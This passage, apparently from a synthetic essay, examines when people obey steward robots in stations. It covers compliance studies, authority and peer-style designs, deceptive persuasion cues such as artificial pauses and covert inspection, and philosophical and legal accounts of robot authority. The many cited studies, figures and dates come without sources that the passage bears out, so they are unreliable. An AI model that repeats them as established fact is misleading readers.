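| Dormitory, plain robot, people alone | Let it in | 3 of 16 people | The building would have stayed secure |
| Dormitory, robot with cookies, people alone | Let it in | 16 of 21 people | The building would have stayed secure |
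| Staged fire | Go to an unfamiliar exit | 26 of 26 people | They could have used the marked exit |

Combining some of these studies would give a compliance rate that depends on how many people each team happened to study. The queue, the building exit and the staged fire together give 136 out of 165, or 82%. If the queue trial had run for another ten days with the same results, the combined rate would have risen to 86%.

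The studies also measure compliance differently. The queue trial counted incidents, and a family that lined up at the third request counted as complying. The Harvard study counted a group of five as one case. In Manitoba, a participant who obeyed the robot for an hour and then left counted as disobedient, because participants had to continue for the full 80 minutes to count as obedient.

The people also differed, since those at the Sydney exit were leaving a building and those in Manitoba had volunteered for an experiment. Washburn and colleagues point out that agreeing to take part is already a small act of compliance, which makes people more likely to agree to later requests. Passengers at a station have not made that first agreement.

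Even the same request can produce very different compliance rates. When Weerawardhana and colleagues showed people videos of a robot asking them to unplug the cable, 66% said they would do it for one robot and 88% for another. In the online study, the figure was 32%. Since one team's results varied this much for a single request, an average across different robots, countries and requests can't predict what will happen on a staircase.

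### Why a high rate is not proof of good behaviour

If a robot is judged by its compliance rate, everyone who obeys counts as a success, including those who should not have obeyed. Suppose two steward robots each give 1,000 directions, 900 right and 100 wrong. People obey 95% of the first robot's directions, whether right or wrong. The second robot explains itself and shows people the crowd below, so they can sometimes tell when it is mistaken. They obey 95% of its right directions but only 20% of its wrong ones.

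| | Right directions obeyed | Wrong directions obeyed | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that gives no reasons | 855 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| Robot that explains itself | 855 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 87.5% |

The robot that explains itself is clearly the better one, because it gets just as many people to follow its right directions and misleads 75 fewer. Its overall compliance rate is lower, so an operator who looked only at that rate would choose the other robot.

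Some people have good reason to ignore a direction that is right for everyone else. If a doctor at a station is trying to reach a patient and turns back because a robot tells her to, the robot's compliance rate goes up, but her patient has to wait. A robot could also raise its rate by frightening people or blocking their way, and the rate alone would not show this.

A station that tests a steward robot should count compliance with right and wrong directions separately, and record how often people had a good reason to refuse. It has to look for the wrong directions that people obeyed, because passengers will rarely know that a detour was needless. Staff could review a random sample of each day's recordings, including those of people who turned back without speaking, and compare what the robot told people with how full the stairs were at that moment.

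## What makes people more or less willing to obey a robot

Designers disagree about how to get passengers to follow a station robot's directions once the station has checked them. Some try to make the robot more authoritative. They think people ignore robots because they don't take them seriously, and that a robot that acts like a guard would be harder to dismiss. Others have the robot speak as a helpful peer, because they believe people resent orders from a machine and will be put off by a bossy one. Both sides can cite experiments that support their view.

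### Acting like a guard

An authority cue is a feature, such as a uniform or a stern voice, that makes a robot seem entitled to direct people. Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues dressed their queue robot as a security guard to give it such a cue. Movement can be a cue too. In *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians*, Mizumaru, Satake and colleagues (2019) recorded a human guard approaching people, either to admonish them or for a friendly purpose. The guard's paths were similar, but when admonishing, the guard walked slightly faster, at 1.3 metres per second instead of 1.1, and took a shortcut at the end. The researchers then had a robot approach people who were using a smartphone while walking. Significantly more of them complied when the robot copied the admonishing approach than when it copied the friendly one.

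This may have little to do with authority. The shortcut puts the robot abruptly in front of the pedestrian, where someone absorbed in a phone is more likely to notice it than at their side. A robot in front is also harder to walk past.

*Stop Ignoring Me!* (Schneider, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of why people ignore robots that admonish them. Over four days in a shopping mall, a robot asked 160 people to stop using their phones while walking, and about half ignored it. In interviews with 19 people, those who had ignored the robot justified themselves by playing down the encounter. Psychologists call this trivialisation, and it eases the discomfort of doing something one knows is wrong. A robot makes this easy because people can tell themselves that a machine's opinion doesn't count. The researchers then wrote a message that anticipated this excuse. When the robot admonished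 another 167 people, significantly fewer ignored it if it used the new message.

A steward robot could do something similar by saying, "I'm only a robot, but the platform really is full." This concedes the objection to the robot and directs attention to the crowd, so it may persuade even someone who will never accept a machine's authority.

Punishment is a much harsher way for a robot to be taken seriously. *Castigation by Robot*, a book chapter on the ethics of robots punishing people, argues that robots in positions of authority would need to be able to punish, because people in those positions often do. In *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, Jois and Wagner (2021) had participants sort coloured chips under time pressure while either a human or a robotic exoskeleton punished their mistakes. Participants made more mistakes under the threat of punishment by the robot, and they tended to go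 along with its punishments less often than with the human's. If the threat of punishment makes people worse at a simple task, it is a poor choice at the top of a staircase, where the robot needs them to turn round calmly.

### Hinting at hidden abilities

In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to give a robot authority without making it harsh or giving it an official role. In many robot experiments, a hidden operator controls the robot and keeps it from seeming suspiciously clever. The team interviewed 11 researchers about how they do this, then designed a robot to do the opposite. It chatted freely instead of giving short answers, replied after anything from half a second to five seconds, moved at an uneven speed, and commented on what a visitor was doing while it faced away from them. The team hoped people would sense that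 the robot had advanced abilities, or perhaps a human operator, and respect it more.

In the study, 942 people in Taiwan watched videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper guiding a museum visitor. Half saw it use the four behaviours and half saw a plainer version. The participants then imagined that Pepper had asked them to fill in a questionnaire, walk with it to its charger, donate 1,000 yen and listen to an advertisement. Those who had seen the four behaviours agreed to an average of 3.53 of the four requests, against 3.42 among those who had seen the plainer version, a difference of about one extra yes for every nine people.

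But these participants felt less authority in the room, scoring it 3.87 against 4.09. They didn't rate the robot as significantly more capable, or as more likely to be under human control. The team used a mediation analysis to separate the part of the effect that came through felt authority from the part that didn't. People who felt one point more authority agreed to about 0.1 more requests. Since the four behaviours lowered felt authority by 0.21 points, this should have lowered the number of requests people agreed to by about 0.02. The rest of the effect was an increase of 0.13, making the overall rise 0.11.

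It is unclear what the other route was. Chang and colleagues suspect that people answered the question about authority with the museum in mind, so their answers didn't measure the robot's own authority. They also suggest that people may have complied because the chattier robot seemed to understand them, which would mean it succeeded as a helpful peer rather than as an authority.

The effect is also small and uneven across the requests. More than half of it comes from the advertisement, which 464 of 470 people agreed to hear from the chattier robot and 432 of 472 from the plainer one. The counts for the four requests give averages of 3.66 and 3.54, which are higher than the averages the team reports, but the gap is nearly the same.

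A robot's height may also matter, since people tend to see taller humans as more persuasive and more like leaders. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Matter of Height* with a wheeled service table that they could make taller by adding a module. The table approached each of 44 students while they waited for course credit, thinking the experiment was over. It carried a tablet with a request to answer 300 questions as a favour. Similar numbers of students picked up the tablet at either height, but those who met the 95-centimetre table answered 133 questions on average, compared with 81 for the 132-centimetre table. The taller table also made students less comfortable.

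The study had few students, and its result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The robot was also a piece of furniture asking a favour of people seated in armchairs, so the study can't tell us whether making Hangzhou's much taller traffic robots shorter would make people more willing to obey them. Still, the result shows that designers can't assume a cue will work for a robot just because it works for a human.

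### Speaking as a helper

The best-known evidence for the peer approach comes from an experiment in Canada with 32 people. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, gave them memory and attention tasks hard enough to make advice welcome. Participants gave an answer, heard a suggestion from the robot Pepper and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter and no one else was in the room, while for the others Saunderson ran the experiment and Pepper helped.

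The robot Pepper changed people's answers more when it was a helper than when it was in charge. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that its persuasiveness was around 60% as a helper, compared with around 45% for women and 25% for men when it was in charge. Only 16 people met the robot in charge, so the difference between women and men is based on a small number of each.

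Saunderson and Nejat suggest several explanations. People may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, may find its behaviour domineering, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy. The set-up may also have affected the result. Participants who met the robot in charge walked into the room expecting a person, and Saunderson, watching through a camera, saw that most were visibly uncomfortable at first. The helper robot had a human researcher to vouch for it, so its advantage may have come partly from human authority. A steward robot could also use that authority by saying that it is helping the station staff.

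The robot was also more persuasive when it offered money for correct answers than when it took money away for wrong ones. But the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes the rewards as coming before the penalties. If everyone did the tasks in that order, practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference.

*Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) reports a study in which a robot worked for 13 days in late 2020 in a Japanese shop selling a football team's merchandise. It greeted customers, led them to products and asked anyone without a face mask to put one on. The shop's staff had told the researchers that they found admonishing strangers stressful and did it as rarely as possible. The robot was therefore meant to be friendly most of the time, to admonish politely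 and never to admonish anyone by mistake. People who tried an early version found "Please put on a mask" harsh, so the robot asked "Would you please put on a mask?" and thanked those who did.

As in the queue trial, a human operator confirmed each case before the robot spoke. This check mattered because the mask detector was right about only 152 of 179 people. Only four of the 179 had no mask, so at least 23 of the detector's 27 failures involved people who were wearing one. Without the operator, the robot might have admonished several customers who were wearing masks for each one who wasn't.

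Of the four people the robot admonished, three put on a mask or pulled theirs up, and the fourth, a preschool-age girl, walked away. Four cases are too few to establish a compliance rate. In interviews, 27 of 30 customers who had used the robot's guiding service accepted that it should also admonish people. Some said a reprimand from a machine would hurt less because there was no feeling behind it. However, the robot had not admonished any of the 30.

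One staff member thought customers would follow the robot because they would assume it was stating a rule, whereas they might ask a human "Why?" If so, even a friendly robot can gain authority by being impersonal.

A robot can be both polite and direct. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, found that people considered direct, formal politeness more effective and more appropriate for a robot than indirect, informal politeness. Participants judged only the robot's words, so the result doesn't show whether they would obey. Still, it supports saying "The stairs are closed. Please use the stairs on your left" rather than hinting chattily that the other stairs are nicer.

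### When a direction feels like a threat

Supporters of the peer approach worry most about reactance, the urge to resist a demand because it feels like a threat to one's freedom. The man on the stairs who objects to taking orders from a machine is a likely example.

Reactance can show in what people do or in what they feel. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, use a definition from research on warning systems for the first. Let *A* be the action that the situation requires. There is reactance if

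P(*A* | the robot gives a direction) < P(*A* | it gives none).

A robot can make people less likely to do the right thing by telling them to do it. Suppose 40 of every 100 passengers use the other stairs because of a sign. If only 30 do so once a robot starts telling them to, the robot has made matters worse and the station should switch it off. If 60 do so, the robot has increased compliance.

The feelings are harder to observe because a person can decline a request without irritation or obey while fuming. Boos and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people about their thoughts and feelings where possible.

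*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study in which 335 people imagined standing at a small lift with heavy shopping, short of time, when a delivery robot arrived. The lift had room for only one of them. The robot either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or commanded "Let me go first!", and in both cases explained that it was carrying food that would get cold. Participants who gave way had to sit through a 30-second wait, which made agreeing slightly inconvenient.

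People found the robot's command less polite and less acceptable than its appeal, and they felt more reactance to it. But they were no less willing to give way after a command than when the robot asked for nothing. Without a request, 34% to 48% of people would let the robot go first, depending on the group. The range was 50% to 65% after a command and 62% to 83% after an appeal.

The appeal did better than the command in all three of Babel and colleagues' comparisons, by 18, 18 and 6 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they conclude that the appeal was no more effective. However, the lack of significance is more likely due to the small groups than to the wording making no difference.

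People's expectations of the robot also affected whether they obeyed it. Before the encounter, the researchers told some people that the robot would give priority to humans, and told others that it would not always do so. The highest compliance rate, 83%, came from people who expected an assertive robot and then heard it ask politely. The researchers suggest that society may need to stop treating service robots as inferiors. A simpler explanation is that people who expect a robot to go first anyway have little to lose by agreeing.

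Politeness made little difference once the robot had overridden a refusal. Some participants expected the robot to wait and said they would go first, but it took the lift anyway. Their reactance averaged 5.6 after a polite appeal and 5.5 after a command, compared with 2.4 and 3.1 among people who had agreed to give way. A steward robot that says "please" and then rolls into a passenger's path is likely to provoke the same reaction.

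### Why the results can all be true

These studies look contradictory mainly because the robots asked people for different things. Many of the pedestrians with phones probably knew they were being inconsiderate, so the robot only had to get their attention and be taken seriously. The people in Saunderson and Nejat's experiment wanted the right answer and had to decide whether the robot's advice was good. A commanding manner may help in the first case but not the second. The students with the tablet were doing a favour, and people do favours more readily for something they like.

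The stakes also differed. Ignoring the robot in the mall had no consequences for the pedestrian, while participants in the memory tasks could lose money by following bad advice. In none of the studies were other people in danger, as they are in the case of the closed staircase, and a serious reason might outweigh any effect of the robot's tone.

Some of the results come from real encounters and others from imagined ones. In Chang and colleagues' study, about 98% of people agreed to donate 1,000 yen, but agreeing was easy because they didn't have to hand over any money. Watching a video also can't reproduce the feeling of a machine driving straight at you. The mall studies recorded what people did in real encounters, but provided little evidence of how those who complied felt afterwards.

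The two approaches can also be combined, because a robot's role and its manner are separate choices. The shop robot enforced a rule while speaking like a friendly assistant, and the lift robot did best when people expected it to be firm and it spoke politely. No study described here compares a guard-like robot with a peer-like one on the same staircase, so a station would have to run that comparison itself. It could sensibly start by putting up signs before the stairs saying that a robot is helping staff manage the crowd, and by having the robot make polite, direct requests with a reason. Compliance rates cannot show whether this role also entitles the robot to obedience.

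### Persuading and misleading

A station shouldn't use every technique that gets more people to comply. Showing a passenger a live picture of the packed landing gives them true information that bears on their choice. Telling them that an officer is watching, when nobody is, works only by deceiving them. One test is whether the technique would still work if the robot explained it. The picture would still work if the robot said it was showing how full the landing is, but the claim about the officer would fail if the robot admitted making it up to get the passenger to turn back.

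Many techniques, such as a shorter body, a gentle voice or a quicker approach, give people no information about the stairs but needn't create a false belief either. They are acceptable if they fit the facts. An urgent approach is honest when the danger is urgent, but if a robot rushes at everyone regardless of the danger, people will reasonably mistake a trivial matter for a serious one.

Friendliness can mislead people as easily as authority can. Staff at the Japanese shop sometimes pretended to tidy the shelves while watching a suspicious customer, and the researchers gave their robot a similar strategy. It checked people's faces while moving around and appearing sociable, so a customer could enjoy its greeting without realising they were being inspected. This does little harm if the only consequence is a polite request to wear a mask. It would be much more serious if a robot talked like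 a helpful friend and sent recordings to the police. Such a robot should tell people about the recordings before they decide how to respond.

Appeals to the robot's feelings are harder to classify. Popular Science reports that in an earlier study by Saunderson, lines such as "I'll be happy if you do this" persuaded people better than logical arguments, even though the participants knew that the robot had no such feelings. Nobody was strictly deceived, but the robot's happiness is no reason to take another staircase. A robot steward that says it is sad distracts passengers from the danger to the people below.

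Chang and colleagues' four behaviours are the hardest case because some of them can be honest. If a robot can hold a conversation, talking with people shows them that ability and lets them ask why the stairs are closed. If it can see behind itself through other cameras, commenting on something behind its back reveals a real ability, although it should also say where the cameras are. Uneven movement is honest when the robot is adjusting its distance from someone.

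The random pauses cannot be defended this way. The researchers intended them to make people feel that the robot was thinking or that a human might be typing, but a program had chosen their length at random. The researchers also suggest that a robot unable to handle many topics could keep asking questions, which would give the impression that it was trying to understand. A passenger who explains an emergency to such a robot may believe that help is coming, even though the robot has understood nothing.

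There is no clear sign that the design misled participants. It was meant to make the robot seem more capable or more likely to be under human control, but participants didn't rate the robot with the four behaviours significantly higher on either. If the pauses didn't mislead anyone, they probably didn't increase compliance either, and some participants complained that the replies were slow. The researchers tested all four behaviours together, so it's unclear whether the gain came entirely from the conversation. A designer can avoid the risk of misleading people by keeping the conversation, dropping the artificial pauses and testing whether compliance falls.

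When a staircase is dangerously full, the robot already has an excellent reason to give people for turning back, so a small deception may add little, even if someone responsible for the stairs might think it worthwhile to prevent a crush. The deception would make more of a difference when the robot was wrong, because people would turn back even from an empty staircase.

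## Whether a robot can have authority over people

Suppose the steward robot deceives nobody and the stairs are dangerously full. The man who objects to taking orders from a machine can accept both points and still ask why he has to do what it says. He is asking whether the robot has practical authority, meaning that people have a duty to follow its directions just because it gave them.

### Having authority, seeming to have it and being obeyed

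A swindler in a police uniform has no authority over drivers, even if they all believe he does and pull over, while a real traffic officer still has authority when drivers ignore her. People can also obey without believing in anyone's authority, as when someone in a fire follows a robot because they can't think of anything else to do.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticize theorists of automated decisions for often confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. The mistake is easy to make because the word has two meanings. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats legitimacy as both a descriptive and a prescriptive idea, so a "legitimate" ruler may be one people accept or one they ought to accept.

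Being justified in forcing people to do something isn't the same as having authority over them either. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of locking up people with dangerous diseases to protect the public. This may be justified, but it uses force on the patients, not authority. A station could likewise be right to lock a gate across the stairs, but the gate wouldn't give anyone a duty to stay off them.

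In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams explains what authority adds by comparing a colleague with a boss. If a colleague asks you to come to a meeting, you weigh the request against other considerations, and a heavy workload may outweigh it. If your boss orders you to come, that settles the matter, at least as far as work is concerned. The order's force also comes from who gave it and not from its merits, which is why a parent can answer a child's "why?" with "because I told you to". Saying that the steward robot has authority is therefore a strong claim. The robot can give passengers an excellent reason to turn back just by telling them that the platform is full. If it had authority, its telling them to turn back would oblige them to do so even if they didn't see the point.

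### The service argument

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. His answer, the service conception, is roughly that obeying is justified when it helps you do what you already had reason to do. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, set out his conditions, which give the following argument on the staircase:

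1. Passengers already have reasons to stay off a dangerously crowded staircase, because they could get hurt and could hurt the people below.
2. They will act on those reasons better by following the robot than by judging for themselves (Raz's normal justification condition).
3. Here it matters more to get the answer right than to decide for oneself (the independence condition).
4. When both conditions hold, the direction binds passengers and takes the place of their own weighing of those reasons (pre-emption).

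A passenger at the top of a staircase can see one flight of steps, while the robot directing them has a camera over the landing below. Star and Delmas compare such cases to a speed limit. A driver who tries to work out the fastest safe speed on every stretch of road will do worse in the long run than one who follows the limit without reconsidering it. Raz holds that this makes the limit itself a reason to drive no faster.

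The usual defence of pre-emption, in which a person follows the robot's direction instead of weighing it as one more piece of evidence, is the "track-record" argument. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this argument to AI systems. Suppose that over 1,000 journeys the robot is right 950 times about whether the stairs are safe, a passenger at the top is right 700 times, and their mistakes are unrelated.

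| | Passenger right | Passenger wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 665 | 285 |
| Robot wrong | 35 | 15 |

The robot and the passenger disagree 320 times, and the robot is right in 285 of those cases. A passenger who always follows the robot is right 950 times. One who tosses a coin whenever they disagree is right about 825 times, and one who always trusts their own eyes is right only 700 times. Overruling the robot makes the passenger right less often, unless the passenger can tell which disagreements are among the 35 in which the robot is wrong.

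The doctor on her way to a patient doesn't dispute how full the stairs are, but the robot's direction didn't take her patient into account. She would act on her reasons better by using her own judgement than by obeying, so the normal justification condition fails and the direction doesn't bind her. Raz allowed for such cases by saying that an authority's direction replaces only some of a person's other reasons. Here, those are most plausibly the reasons the station weighed when it closed the stairs. It must have known that people would be in a hurry, so a passenger who is late for work can't claim an exception, but it may never have thought about a medical emergency.

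Whether the robot has authority over the father looking for his daughter depends largely on what it tells him. "Use the other stairs" does not help him find her. "Wait here, staff are looking for her on the cameras" would probably help more than going down, if it is true. On Raz's theory, a robot can therefore have authority over one passenger and not the next, or gain authority by giving a better direction.

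But passengers can't see the robot's record. Raz also required that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani bases a critique of his theory on this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A first-time visitor can't tell whether the robot is right 950 times in 1,000 or 500. The station could publish the figure, or the robot could show a picture of the landing. But a passenger who can see the crush no longer needs to rely on the robot's judgment. The picture supports the robot's authority only over time. A commuter who has checked it on twenty mornings and found the robot right each time has grounds to turn back on the twenty-first without looking.

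Obedience also matters in Raz's theory. He thought political authorities normally need some power over people to be legitimate, because much of their value lies in coordinating what people do. If everyone else ignores the robot, one passenger's detour achieves little. But partial compliance still helps on a staircase, because each person who turns back takes some pressure off those below.

One possible objection concerning the independence condition is that adults should choose their own stairs. Adams's examples of decisions that belong to a person's self-determination are friendships, family life and choice of profession. Choosing a staircase is much less personal, and the danger falls partly on others. The objection is stronger against a robot that tells a cyclist to wear a helmet, because the cyclist's own head is at risk.

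The last step, from good advice to a binding direction, is the most doubtful. Adams points out that it is often rational to defer to someone who has no standing to demand deference. When strangers tell smokers to stop smoking, the smokers commonly respond, "Who do you think you are?" Hershovitz (2011), in *The Role of Authority*, likewise objects that being able to play an authority's role isn't enough to make someone an authority.

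A defender of Raz can reply that the stranger fails the independence condition because smoking is the smoker's own business. But that reply doesn't work for a passenger who leans over the balustrade and shouts that the landing is packed. Everyone at the top should turn back because she knows about the crowd, yet it would be odd to accuse those who don't of disobeying her. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) distinguishes practical authorities, which give people reasons to act, from epistemic ones, which give them reasons to believe. A robot with a good camera may well be an epistemic authority on crowds. The service argument shows that passengers should usually believe such a robot and therefore turn back, but it is less convincing as proof that they have to obey it.

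### The standing argument

The philosopher Stephen Darwall has an account of what the passenger at the balustrade lacks. As Star and Delmas present it, a demand makes sense only between people who can hold one another responsible. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move. You are not just informing him that it hurts. You are claiming a right, and he has to answer to you if he stays put. A bystander can make the demand too, as a member of the same moral community. Superior knowledge doesn't give anyone this standing, so the robot's camera is beside the point. Applied to robots, Darwall's view suggests this argument:

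1. Having authority over people includes being able to hold them responsible if they disobey.
2. Only a being that is itself morally responsible can do that.
3. Robots are not morally responsible for what they do.
4. So robots have no authority over people.

Drivers ought to obey the speed limit even though a road sign can't reproach anyone, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that authority involves holding people responsible. Darwall answers that Raz's examples work only where people already owe each other something. Drivers owe care to other road users, and the limit specifies what that care requires. On the stairs, passengers owe it to the people on the landing not to add to the crush. If someone pushes past the robot, those people, not the robot, have a complaint against him.

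Star and Delmas side with Raz against what they regard as Darwall's strongest criticism. They also prefer a much thinner definition of practical authority, as normative authority over action rather than belief. A robot might qualify under this definition, but the man on the stairs would still want to know whom he has to answer to.

Whether authority requires moral responsibility is also open to dispute. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves the question open, but discusses what would follow if the answer were yes. An AI system would then resemble a child who gives orders to her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey.

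The example of the child is inconclusive, since her orders could fail because nobody has put her in charge rather than because she lacks responsibility. If her parents put her in charge of the biscuit tin for the afternoon, her siblings would have some duty to do as she says about biscuits, although she would be no more responsible than she was that morning.

Earp and colleagues also imagine an AI teacher so good that pupils come to feel obliged to obey it, and not only because it stands in for a human. Even if that feeling were sincere and widespread, it would show only that the pupils believed the AI had authority.

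Earp and colleagues report general agreement that AI systems are not moral agents, though robots might one day become morally responsible. If a person at the station wrongly turned a woman away, that person could explain the mistake and make up for it. If the steward robot did so, it could apologise and the station could switch it off, but neither response would give her anyone who has to explain the mistake and make up for it.

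Even if the standing argument succeeds, it doesn't leave passengers free to ignore the robot. A robot without authority may still be warning them of a danger, and they have a duty to other people not to make that danger worse.

### The delegation argument

At a red light, drivers stop for a box of lamps. Nobody thinks the box has a right to give orders or deserves blame when it sticks on red. It carries the authority of the public body that put it there. A station could defend its robot in the same way:

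1. The people who run the station have authority to close the stairs.
2. People with authority can use a device to announce what they have decided.
3. The robot is such a device.
4. So passengers should treat its direction as coming from the people who run the station.

This avoids the problem of responsibility because humans remain answerable for the decision. The robot also doesn't need authority of its own, just as the traffic light doesn't.

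The station's authority has limits, and the robot's can't go beyond them. Earp and colleagues note that a military commander can give a soldier orders on the battlefield but can't tell her how long to spend playing video games off duty. Similarly, a station may close a staircase but has no authority to tell passengers to exercise more. *The Death of the Legal Author* adds that legal authority always depends on a norm that confers it, so local law determines whether passengers have a legal duty to obey.

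The comparison with a traffic light is harder to defend, because a traffic light shows everyone the same few signals, while a robot may choose whom to address and what to say. It may make those choices with software that nobody wrote line by line.

Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that when a machine only applies pre-programmed rules, the people who set it up are probably the ones exercising power. But if its behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, the machine itself may be exercising power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) stresses that this wouldn't make the machine morally responsible. This poses a problem for the delegation argument, because a robot could then make decisions about people that no human had made and that the robot couldn't answer for.

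Existing robots fall somewhere in between. A human operator chose whom the queue robot in Japan would admonish. In Hangzhou, software picks out the riders to admonish.

Unlike a traffic light, which treats everyone alike, a robot can be unfair in whom it addresses, even when every direction it gives is correct. Suppose 100 people in dark coats and 100 in light coats walk past the closure sign, and the robot's camera detects 45 of those in dark coats and 90 of those in light coats. People in light coats are then twice as likely to be addressed, and the manager could not justify the difference.

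The robot's wording also affects whether it has authority. When it says "The stairs are closed", it repeats the manager's decision. If a language model in the robot comes up with "Stand behind that pillar until I tell you to move", the robot has no authority to pass on, because the manager made no such decision.

A human steward can answer for her own choices, and her manager can answer for appointing her. The station can therefore leave her plenty of discretion, and passengers needn't ask whether the manager approved each sentence. When a robot chooses, only the humans behind it can answer for the choice, and they can do so honestly only if they could foresee or at least review it. Earp and colleagues warn that AI systems can hide who is in control. The systems' providers may keep more influence than they admit, while human operators take a disproportionate share of the blame.

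The delegation argument therefore works well for a robot with a short list of directions, a published rule about whom it addresses, and records that somebody reads. The argument weakens with every choice the software makes on its own.

### The right people, the right way and reasons

Lazar argues that good results aren't enough to justify power over people, and that the right people must also hold it and use it in the right way. A steward robot that prevents a crush by closing the stairs serves a good end, but that doesn't show who should have made the decision or how the robot should treat people who object.

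*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) draws on the rule of law to explain how power should be used. It argues that the powerful should use no more power than they need, follow rules that people know in advance, and treat like cases alike. People who face an adverse decision should also be able to see the evidence for it and contest it. A passenger can't contest a robot's direction if the robot only repeats it.

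Lazar thinks the right people to govern are those the community has authorized through democratic procedures. His example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Google and Apple decided how to balance privacy against public health on phones. Lazar thinks this wasn't their decision to make, however well they weighed the two. By the same reasoning, a robot's manufacturer shouldn't decide how many people may be on a public staircase at once, or which emergencies justify an exception.

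It would be unreasonable to hold a vote every time a staircase fills up. Lazar accepts lower standards when less is at stake, and he accepts that a grave and urgent threat can sometimes justify power that does not meet them. But a station that closes the same stairs every weekday at half past five has had time to agree on a procedure with the public body that oversees it.

People must also be able to find out whether the authority is real. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar concludes that the town hasn't given the constables any authority, because they can't show that they have it. One could reply that they do have authority and you have a good excuse for ignoring it, but either way you do nothing wrong by refusing. Passengers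 are in the same position if they can't check whom a robot in a peaked cap works for. Anyone can print a station's logo, so a closure notice on the departure boards would be better proof than a logo on the robot.

Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and can meet this duty by being able to explain their decisions, or their system for making them, when asked. They don't have to give every person an explanation on every occasion. So the robot needn't win an argument at the top of the stairs, but someone at the station must be able to explain afterwards why the stairs were closed and why the robot addressed the people it did.

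Using a locked gate instead of a robot wouldn't avoid these demands. Lazar describes an imaginary digital city called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its inhabitants have no duty to obey, because they can't disobey, but it still matters who decided what to forbid. At the station, a gate would also stop the doctor, who can walk past a robot.

### Whether to build robots for the police at all

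The delegation argument also depends on what kind of organization the robot acts for. In *No Justice, No Robots*, Williams and Haring argue that roboticists should not work with American police forces in any way. They reason that collaborating with a partner risks letting it misuse the technology or gain respectability it doesn't deserve, and may put off students from communities it has harmed. They think researchers should accept these risks only if they have good reason to believe the partner is inclined to act responsibly.

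Williams and Haring find no such grounds in American policing. They point to its origins in slave patrols and the suppression of workers, to federal funding that rewarded drug arrests, and to weak accountability. In Los Angeles, for example, only 5% of civilian complaints against the police ended in the civilian's favour. They think reforms are unlikely to change this.

Robots can spare people dangerous or unpleasant confrontations, as when a bomb-disposal robot keeps an officer away from the blast. Williams and Haring accept that most people would welcome such a robot, but they note that police in Maine used one to bomb the home of a mentally ill resident in 2018. They argue that even a robot nobody misuses helps to legitimise the police and increase their budgets. They would rather develop useful robots with other institutions, such as social services, and they acknowledge that this would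 require dramatically defunding or abolishing existing police forces.

This answer is weak for the near future, because until another institution takes over bomb disposal, refusing to build the robot may leave a person to approach the bomb. It is stronger for confrontations that are unpleasant but not dangerous. Williams and Haring warn of "moral buffering", in which a robot makes it less clear who is responsible for an action. People's reluctance to confront strangers, like that of the Japanese shop's staff, also limits how often they admonish anyone, and a robot has no such reluctance. A steward who has to turn the father away in person may also be more likely to help him look for his daughter.

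Williams and Haring's evidence is about the United States, so a similar case against police robots in Hangzhou or Singapore would need evidence from those cities. Their argument barely applies to a transport company's steward robot unless the company starts sending the robot's recordings to the police.

### What a robot owes someone who refuses

On the service view, people who refuse may know something that the robot doesn't, so it owes them a chance to say so. It also owes them a reason to think that its direction is sound, such as the picture of the landing. Once it has given that reason, it owes them nothing more unless they raise something new. On this view, authority is meant to save people from arguing every case afresh. Drivers, for example, can't expect someone to justify the speed limit at every bend. The direction never bound the doctor, so the robot only has to let her pass.

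On the standing view, the robot can't settle a dispute about whether someone has to obey. It owes the person a chance to appeal to a human who can listen to the complaint and take responsibility if closing the stairs was a mistake. The person doesn't owe the robot an explanation, though they may owe one to the people on the landing.

On the delegation view, the robot's obligations depend on how much it decided for itself. If it only repeated a public closure, its direction needs no more justification at that moment than a red light does, though Lazar would still expect the station to be able to explain the closure later. If its software singled out this passenger or came up with the direction, the passenger can fairly ask for a human to confirm it. Until someone does, the robot should treat the direction as a request.

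If the man objects to taking orders from a machine, the three views together justify offering him a reason, the manager's name and a call to a member of staff. A third reminder wouldn't add to any duty he already has. If nobody at the station answers the call, the manager's decision still stands, but the man has a fair complaint against the station.

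## Whether the law requires anyone to obey a robot

Traffic and railway laws usually make it an offence to disobey certain people, such as police officers, or authorised signs. A robot isn't a person, so ignoring its directions doesn't in itself break these laws. But a robot can carry a sign that people must obey, and it can remind them of rules that already apply.

### On the road

In Great Britain, the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence for a driver or cyclist to neglect or refuse to stop when a constable who is regulating traffic tells them to. In England and Wales, the offence also covers directions from a traffic officer. Pedestrians commit an offence if they continue along or across the carriageway after a traffic officer or a constable in uniform has directed them to stop. A robot can't become a traffic officer, because the *Traffic Management Act 2004* reserves the position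 for "individuals" designated in writing.

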